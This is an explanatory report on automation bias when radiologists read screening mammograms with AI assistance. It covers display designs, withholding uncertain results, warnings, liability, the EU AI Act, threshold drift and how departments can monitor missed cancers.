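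Researchers presented a display of this kind at the RSNA conference in late 2026. According to Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, it sorts mammograms into three zones. A rule-in zone contains positive AI results that the system considers reliable, and a rule-out zone contains reliable negative ones. In the uncertain zone, the display suggests that radiologists rely on their own assessment. The results were:

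| | Unaided | Standard AI | AI with uncertainty zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95.0% |
| Share of negative readings that were correct | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

The gain in sensitivity is very large, although the article's summary gives 93% instead of 95%. Specificity and the area under the curve did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Without AI, a third of the women the readers cleared had cancer, so the test set must have contained a far higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening. The study may also have been small, because the three sensitivities are exactly what 37, 44 and 57 correct readings out of 60 would give. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, told Hall that larger reader studies are needed.

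The figures don't show how readers behaved when the AI was wrong, which is the main test of whether the zones reduce automation bias. The display could make some errors more persuasive. If the AI puts a cancer in the rule-out zone, the reader sees a negative result and is told it is reliable, so they have more reason to dismiss the cancer than with standard AI.

The net effect depends on how many of the AI's errors fall in the uncertain zone. Take the earlier example in which the AI misses 9 cancers per 10,000 women and its influence costs readers 2.9 of them. Suppose that uncertainty zones reduce the loss of sensitivity to 10 points in the uncertain zone but raise it to 50 points in the rule-out zone:

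| AI-missed cancers in the uncertain zone | AI-missed cancers in the rule-out zone | Cancers lost |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 0.7 + 1.0 = 1.7 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.4 + 2.5 = 2.9 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.2 + 3.5 = 3.7 |

With these invented values, the display helps only if at least five of the nine missed cancers fall in the uncertain zone. A developer can count the missed cancers in that zone from past mammograms without involving readers, but measuring how strongly readers respond in each zone requires an experiment.

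In the chest X-ray experiment, physicians also saw the AI's confidence, which ranged from 65% to 94%. When the advice was correct, boxes helped physicians without expertise in the task more than similar images did if the AI's confidence was high. Boxes helped experts more than similar images did if its confidence was low. Perhaps experts need help finding the abnormality mainly in less obvious cases, whereas non-experts act on a box only when the AI's confidence is high. Because the analysis excluded incorrect advice, it does not show whether low confidence led anyone to reject a wrong answer.

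### Withholding doubtful answers

Software can also hide answers that are likely to be wrong, an approach researchers call selective prediction. Developers often estimate its benefit by assuming that people who receive no answer will decide as they would have without AI. Jabbour and colleagues tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine American states.

The clinicians treated written cases of acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or a combination of them. Each clinician read three cases without AI and then six with it. The AI scored each disease separately for each patient. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to a version that replaced the wrong scores with the message "the model defers to you". To imitate an imperfect system, this version also hid some correct scores,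 which made up about 11% of the hidden scores.

These are the results for the predictions that the second version withheld:

| | No AI | AI prediction shown | AI prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients without the disease who received treatment for it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients with the disease who did not receive treatment for it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

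Withholding the predictions removed nearly all of the extra needless treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. The clinicians seem to have responded to the message much as they would to a prediction that the disease was absent, even though they had all confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean that. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have misunderstood it, or that the diseases for which the AI showed a score came to mind more easily.

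When predictions were withheld, overall accuracy was not significantly lower than without AI, but missed treatments rose significantly. The rise was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in their work and 2 points among those who had. The researchers did not test this difference statistically, and familiarity with AI may not explain it, because the experienced users were older and more often physicians.

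The experiment favored selective prediction because the researchers knew the correct diagnoses and could hide every wrong score. A real product has to estimate which of its scores are wrong, usually from the model's uncertainty, so it will still show wrong scores when that uncertainty is low.

Withholding the AI's result could affect mammogram readers differently from the clinicians in the hospital experiment, who had to judge one disease while seeing the AI's scores for others. A mammography product would probably withhold its result for the whole examination. Jabbour and colleagues cite a wildlife conservation experiment in which the AI showed either its whole answer or nothing, and withholding did reduce the harm from wrong answers. A mammography product that hid the score for one region while marking another would be closer to the hospital experiment, and readers might neglect the region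 without a score.

The product would also have to distinguish a withheld result from a negative one. If both appear as an unmarked image, a reader may take an uncertain result as reassurance. In PRAIM, the software tagged clearly normal examinations, so radiologists could tell from a missing tag that the AI had not been able to rule out cancer, and they had reason to look more carefully.

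## Training, responsibility and checks in routine use

After choosing an AI system and how to display its output, a department still has to prepare its readers and notice when something goes wrong. Experts have published plenty of advice on both, but researchers have tested little of it. The main exceptions are laboratory experiments on warning people about the software's mistakes and a trial installation in London where the AI's threshold did not suit current mammograms.

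### Training on a system's own mistakes

Conti and colleagues recommend targeted training against the biases AI can introduce, and Brady and colleagues call it essential to teach radiologists the limits and risks of AI models. Neither group tested whether such teaching reduces errors. Pesapane proposes a syllabus of nine skills for trainees, such as asking whose mammograms the developer used to train the software and noticing when they have started to read faster. He would judge any AI course by whether it teaches radiologists to notice that a tool is failing in their own department, which is a sensible standard but one radiologist's opinion.

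A department can warn its radiologists about the specific kinds of cancer its AI tends to miss if it runs the software on past mammograms and examines the cancers the software fails to flag. A general reminder that AI misses some cancers gives radiologists little to act on. If a department sees 120 cancers a year and its AI flags 85% of them, five years of records would include about 90 missed cancers. That may be enough to show whether the software tends to overlook, say, architectural distortions or cancers in dense breasts.

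The same exercise shows where false alarms are common. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the first human reader recommended recalling 11.8% of women at their first screen, while Google's system flagged only 7.1%. At later screens the AI flagged more women than the human reader did, and the published totals imply rates of about 6.4% and 4.5%. This is probably because the readers could compare later mammograms with earlier ones, while the AI analysed only the four current images. A reader who knows this has a good reason to check a flag against the earlier images.

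Radiologists' knowledge of what the software tends to miss goes out of date when the developer updates it. Those who have learned that one version misses distortions may keep watching for them when the next version misses something else.

Practice cases could teach the same lesson through experience. A radiologist reads a past mammogram alongside AI output that is sometimes wrong, then immediately learns the diagnosis. Routine work provides little of this feedback, because cancers missed by AI are rare and take time to discover. The experiments that showed readers incorrect AI suggestions measured their responses but did not test whether practice changes them, so the case for practice sessions is plausible but indirect.

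Practice could also do harm. If a third of the AI's answers in a session are wrong, readers may decide that the software is unreliable and start to reject correct prompts. A trainer can tell readers how often the system errs in ordinary use. The trainer can also score separately how often readers drop a correct suspicion because the AI marked nothing and how often they reject a correct prompt. The training has worked only if the first mistake becomes rarer without the second becoming more common.

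### Warning readers that the AI can be wrong

Warning people that AI can be wrong takes almost no effort. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) tested the effect of such a warning in three experiments at the University of Warwick. Each had 40 volunteers, mostly young adults, with no training in reading mammograms. After a short lesson on what a mass looks like, they searched for masses that the researchers had pasted into some of the mammograms. Red boxes represented the AI's prompts. Of the images with a mass, 60% had a box around it, 20% had a box in the wrong place, and 20% had no box. A quarter of the images without a mass also had a box.

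Half of the volunteers in each experiment read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers. The other half read a warning. In the first experiment, the warning was a single sentence about the risk of missing a cancer by using the boxes incorrectly. In the other two, the warned volunteers read that people rely on the boxes instead of searching properly, that the boxes are often wrong, and that they should ignore the boxes. The comparison group was asked to use them.

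| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Mild | Strong | Strong |
| Share of images with a mass | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Missed masses, box in the right place | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Missed masses, box in the wrong place | No clear difference | Fewer with the warning | No clear difference |
| Missed masses, no box | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
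| False alarms on images with a false box | No clear difference | Fewer with the warning | Fewer with the warning |

Kunar and Watson conclude that a strong warning reduces over-reliance and keeps the benefit of correct boxes. The result for false alarms is fairly convincing because it appeared twice. The reduction in missed masses was borderline (p = 0.04) and did not recur when the prevalence of masses was lowered to 10%, though that is still far above the rate in screening. The warning also made no clear difference to how often participants missed masses on images without a box. Those images resemble the unmarked mammograms on which readers missed the most cancers in the 2004 experiment by Alberdi and colleagues.

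No group received neutral instructions, so part of the difference may come from the text that encouraged the other volunteers to use the boxes. The strong message also combined a warning with an order to ignore the boxes, which would make little sense in a department that uses the software. Even with that order, the boxes influenced the volunteers. In the third experiment, the warned group was less willing overall to report a mass, which could reduce detections in a clinic.

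Volunteers in the second experiment spent less than two seconds on each image on average, far less than radiologists do. Kunar and Watson acknowledge that the work needs to be repeated with clinicians, and suggest that trainees might benefit most. In the Amsterdam study, videos about AI's strengths and weaknesses made no significant difference to radiologists' errors. A department can still warn its radiologists, but it should not rely on the warning to prevent missed cancers.

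### Who answers for the decision

Traditionally, the clinician is responsible when care does not meet the accepted standard. Brady and colleagues write that when an AI system has contributed, liability may extend to the developer and to the institution that introduced it. They also repeat several radiology societies' 2019 position that ultimate responsibility for AI remains with its human designers and operators. That position doesn't settle how a developer, a hospital and a radiologist would share the blame for a missed cancer.

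Fear of being sued gives radiologists a reason to act on AI prompts even when they consider the marked finding harmless. If a radiologist dismisses a prompt that was correct, the stored image shows that the software marked the cancer and the radiologist overruled it. It is harder to prove that a radiologist dropped a correct suspicion because the AI marked nothing, since the suspicion may never have been recorded. Two radiologists in the brain-aneurysm study described this pressure to act on prompts.

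If radiologists gave in to the pressure to recall every woman the AI flags, they would send many more healthy women for tests. In Warren and colleagues' study, arbitrators would have sent about 2,300 more healthy women for tests this way, roughly 25 for each additional woman with cancer.

Departments can reduce the pressure to follow the AI by agreeing in advance that readers may overrule it. Schiaffino and colleagues recommend that radiologists not have to explain overruling the AI in the report, whereas Pesapane wants them to write one line each time they disagree with it. A department can follow both recommendations by keeping that line in a separate quality log. But if radiologists have to write something only when they disagree, agreeing becomes quicker. Software that automatically records every verdict avoids this problem, and the department can then ask for reasons in a random sample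 of both agreements and disagreements.

### The EU's rule on automation bias

The European Union's AI Act names automation bias in its rule on human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which is set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Providers, usually the manufacturers, must supply such a system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limitations, watch for malfunctions, and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. These duties apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

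Awareness of automation bias is difficult to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A manufacturer might add a warning to the manual, but the Warwick experiments suggest this would have little effect. The manufacturer also has little control over a department's workload or how carefully it trains its readers.

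Most diagnostic AI will count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. According to *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a commentary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, a medical device that uses AI is high-risk if European device law requires an independent body to assess it. The high-risk rules will not apply to these products until 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. Legislators had postponed the date by a year, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared.

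The rule may also become much weaker for medical devices before it takes effect. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, another law firm's commentary, describes a December 2025 European Commission proposal to apply the Act to AI-enabled devices only to a limited extent. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports that on 3 December 2026 the Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the wider reform of device law. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members carry out independent assessments, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. For now, a European department cannot rely on Article 14 to protect its readers from automation bias, although existing device law still applies.

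### What to ask for before the system goes live

Brady and colleagues write that multi-reader studies of AI are difficult and expensive to do well, and that results can depend on whether the AI reads before, alongside or after the radiologist, or sorts the examinations. A buyer should therefore check that the study displayed the AI's output the same way the product does. Brady and colleagues also say that if nobody can explain how a model reaches its answers, it may need stronger evidence, such as data from other centres and a prospective evaluation in a setting close to the intended one.

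They also want regulators to ask developers for information including a product's clinical use, implementation and publications. Because most multi-reader studies measure only the average benefit, a buyer concerned about automation bias should also ask how accurate readers were with and without AI on the cases that the AI got wrong. The manufacturer may already have the data to calculate this.

Brady and colleagues recommend that departments check an AI model's accuracy on their own population before they use it, and then monitor it for changes. A department can do the first check by running the software silently, without anyone using its results, as the NHS did with Google's system. A silent run shows how many women the software flags on local equipment. It also shows how often radiologists reading without AI find cancers that the software misses, a baseline the department can no longer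 measure once everyone reads with AI.

### A threshold that no longer fitted

Before the silent run in London, the researchers had set the threshold for each service with data from 2016. The system began reading examinations in late 2023, and after two weeks it was flagging two to three times as many women as the first human reader.

At that stage, the researchers could not yet judge the AI against cancer outcomes, so they relied on recall rates. They wanted the AI to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first reader, and to cause fewer than 2.5 times the usual number of arbitrations. They raised the threshold at both services:

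| | Service 1: AI | Service 1: first reader | Service 2: AI | Service 2: first reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall rate, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Recall rate, new threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The change brought the first service to the two-point limit but left the second 5.3 points above the human reader, so one adjustment was not enough there, at least by this measure.

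The AI still distinguished cancers from healthy breasts as well as before, with an area under the curve of 0.98 for individual breasts in both the older data and the live run. That figure depends only on how the AI ranks examinations, so it can stay the same while all the scores rise and many more healthy women score above the threshold. A department that asks a manufacturer only for the area under the curve would miss this kind of problem.

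*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* attributes the shift to several changes over the eight years, including newer mammography machines and higher specificity among human readers. In the older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one, so two machines from the same manufacturer can require different thresholds. The researchers expect that a new threshold can correct moderate shifts, but that larger changes in imaging may require retraining the model.

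In London the scores rose, and the extra flags were easy to notice. If the scores had fallen, the software would have flagged fewer women and created less work, so perhaps nobody would have complained. Departments should therefore set a lower limit for the flag rate as well as an upper one.

### What to record

No single figure covers all the ways in which an AI system and its readers can go wrong. A department can combine several, which become available at different times:

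| What to record | What it can reveal | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Share of examinations the AI flags, by machine and software version | A threshold that no longer fits | Within days or weeks |
| The reader's verdict before and after seeing the AI's output | Recalls that readers add or withdraw because of the AI | Immediately |
| Disagreements between reader and AI, with the eventual diagnosis | Correct prompts that readers reject, correct suspicions that they drop | After tests for recalled women, after years for the others |
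| Recall rate, and share of recalled women with cancer | Extra false alarms | Within months |
| Cancers found, split by whether the AI flagged them | Whether readers still find cancers the AI misses | After a year or more |
| Interval cancers, with the AI's earlier result and a review of the earlier mammogram | Visible cancers that both dismissed or overlooked | After two or three years |

Of these, the flag rate is available soonest. In London, the AI finished a median of 18 minutes after the screening examination, while the first human reading came about two days later, so a department could spot a sudden change in flags before any radiologist saw them. But the rate varied considerably from week to week because different women attended, so one unusual week is a reason to look more closely rather than to change the threshold.

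The most direct way to measure the AI's influence is to record the reader's verdict before and after they see its output, but this requires readers to commit to a verdict first. The department can act on such a record before any diagnosis is known. For example, if readers withdrew an intended recall in 1% of 20,000 examinations a year after seeing that the AI had marked nothing, a colleague who had not seen the AI's output could read all 200 of them, fewer than one a day. No study described here has tested this safeguard.

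If readers see the AI's output from the start, there is no earlier verdict to record. A programme could instead hide the output for a random 5% of examinations and compare how often readers detect AI-missed cancers with and without it. At a site that screens 20,000 women a year, the hidden sample would include only about one such cancer a year, too few for a useful comparison. In a national programme with two million examinations a year, it would include about 90, which would be enough.

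### Why routine figures reveal missed cancers slowly

Suppose 20,000 women a year attend a site with a single reader, and 120 of them have cancer. The AI flags 85% of the cancers and misses 18. Without AI, the reader would find 71% of those 18, or about 13. If the reader responds to the AI's misses as Taib and colleagues' readers did, the reader would find only 39%, or about 7.

Six women a year then leave with a negative result when they would otherwise have been recalled. Suppose also that the reader finds 90% of the flagged cancers either way, that the site recalls 4% of women, and that interval cancers are as common as in MASAI's control group. The site's annual figures would change as follows:

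| | Without the AI's influence | With it | Usual variation by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 800 | 794 | ± 55 |
| Cancers found at screening | 105 | 99 | ± 20 |
| Interval cancers over two years | 35 | At most 41 | ± 12 |
| AI-missed cancers found at screening | 13 of 18 | 7 of 18 | ± 4 |

The first three figures could easily change this much from one year to the next without any AI. Even if the site knew its earlier detection rate exactly, it would need about 24 years of screening to have an 80% chance of confirming the fall in cancers found. If prompts also helped the reader find 5 percentage points more of the flagged cancers, the total would return to 104, and the site would have no reason to suspect that its reader was missing six cancers a year that they used to find.

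Only the last row shows a change larger than chance usually produces, but it is the hardest figure to obtain. The site has to know how many of the AI-missed cancers its reader found before it introduced the AI. If its only baseline is one year's count, also 13 of 18, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in eleven. The site also has to wait for the missed cancers to be found, either as interval cancers or at the next screen.

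Sites can speed this up by pooling their results. Ten such sites would have 180 AI-missed cancers a year, and readers would find about 70 of them instead of 128. One year of screening would leave little doubt about a fall that large, although the wait for follow-up would be the same. Pooling only works if the sites use the same software in the same way, or at least record the version, threshold and workflow so that analysts can separate the results by these differences.

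False alarms are much easier to detect than missed cancers. If the AI raised the site's recall rate from 4% to 5%, the reader would recall about 83 women a month instead of 67, and the change would be clear within a few months. A department that monitors only its recall rate will therefore tend to correct the errors that cause needless tests but not the ones that cause missed cancers.

### Retesting after a change

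Testing the software on a stored set of local cases can reveal a fault long before the annual figures do. In her editorial, which Hall quotes, Clauser recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate dataset that represents its own population.

After an update, the department runs the old and new versions on the same images, so any difference comes from the software. If the old version flags 170 of 200 stored cancers and the new one flags 165, the net loss of five could consist of 15 cancers that only the old version flagged and 10 that only the new one flagged. The 15 are worth reviewing closely, because readers may have learned to rely on the AI for cancers of that kind. The test should use the department's usual threshold and include enough healthy women to measure false alarms.

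A site cannot use stored images to test a new mammography machine, because they came from the old one, but the flag rate can help. If a new machine raised the rate from 6.3% to 10.9%, as the newer Hologic model did, a site with about 385 examinations a week would see weekly flags rise from about 24 to 42, an increase that chance alone would seldom produce.

Checking that the AI still finds cancers on the new machine takes much longer. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimates that researchers need 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers to measure sensitivity to within 5 percentage points for one group of women. The same number would be a reasonable target for one machine, but a site that finds 105 cancers a year would need 17 to 23 months to reach it. The paper's figure of 10,000 to 15,000 examinations for this many cancers seems too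 low, because finding them at its own detection rate of 8 per 1,000 would take about 19,000 to 25,000.

A stored set tests only the software. To test the readers as well, a department could add past cancers that the AI missed to the ordinary worklist, much as Evans and colleagues did in their experiment on rare cancers. Twenty such cases a year would roughly double the number of AI-missed cancers that readers at the example site see. Readers would learn immediately whether they had found each cancer, and within a year the department would know how many they find when the AI marks nothing. The department would have to keep the test cases out of the real screening records and tell readers that the worklist contains them, which might make readers more careful than usual.
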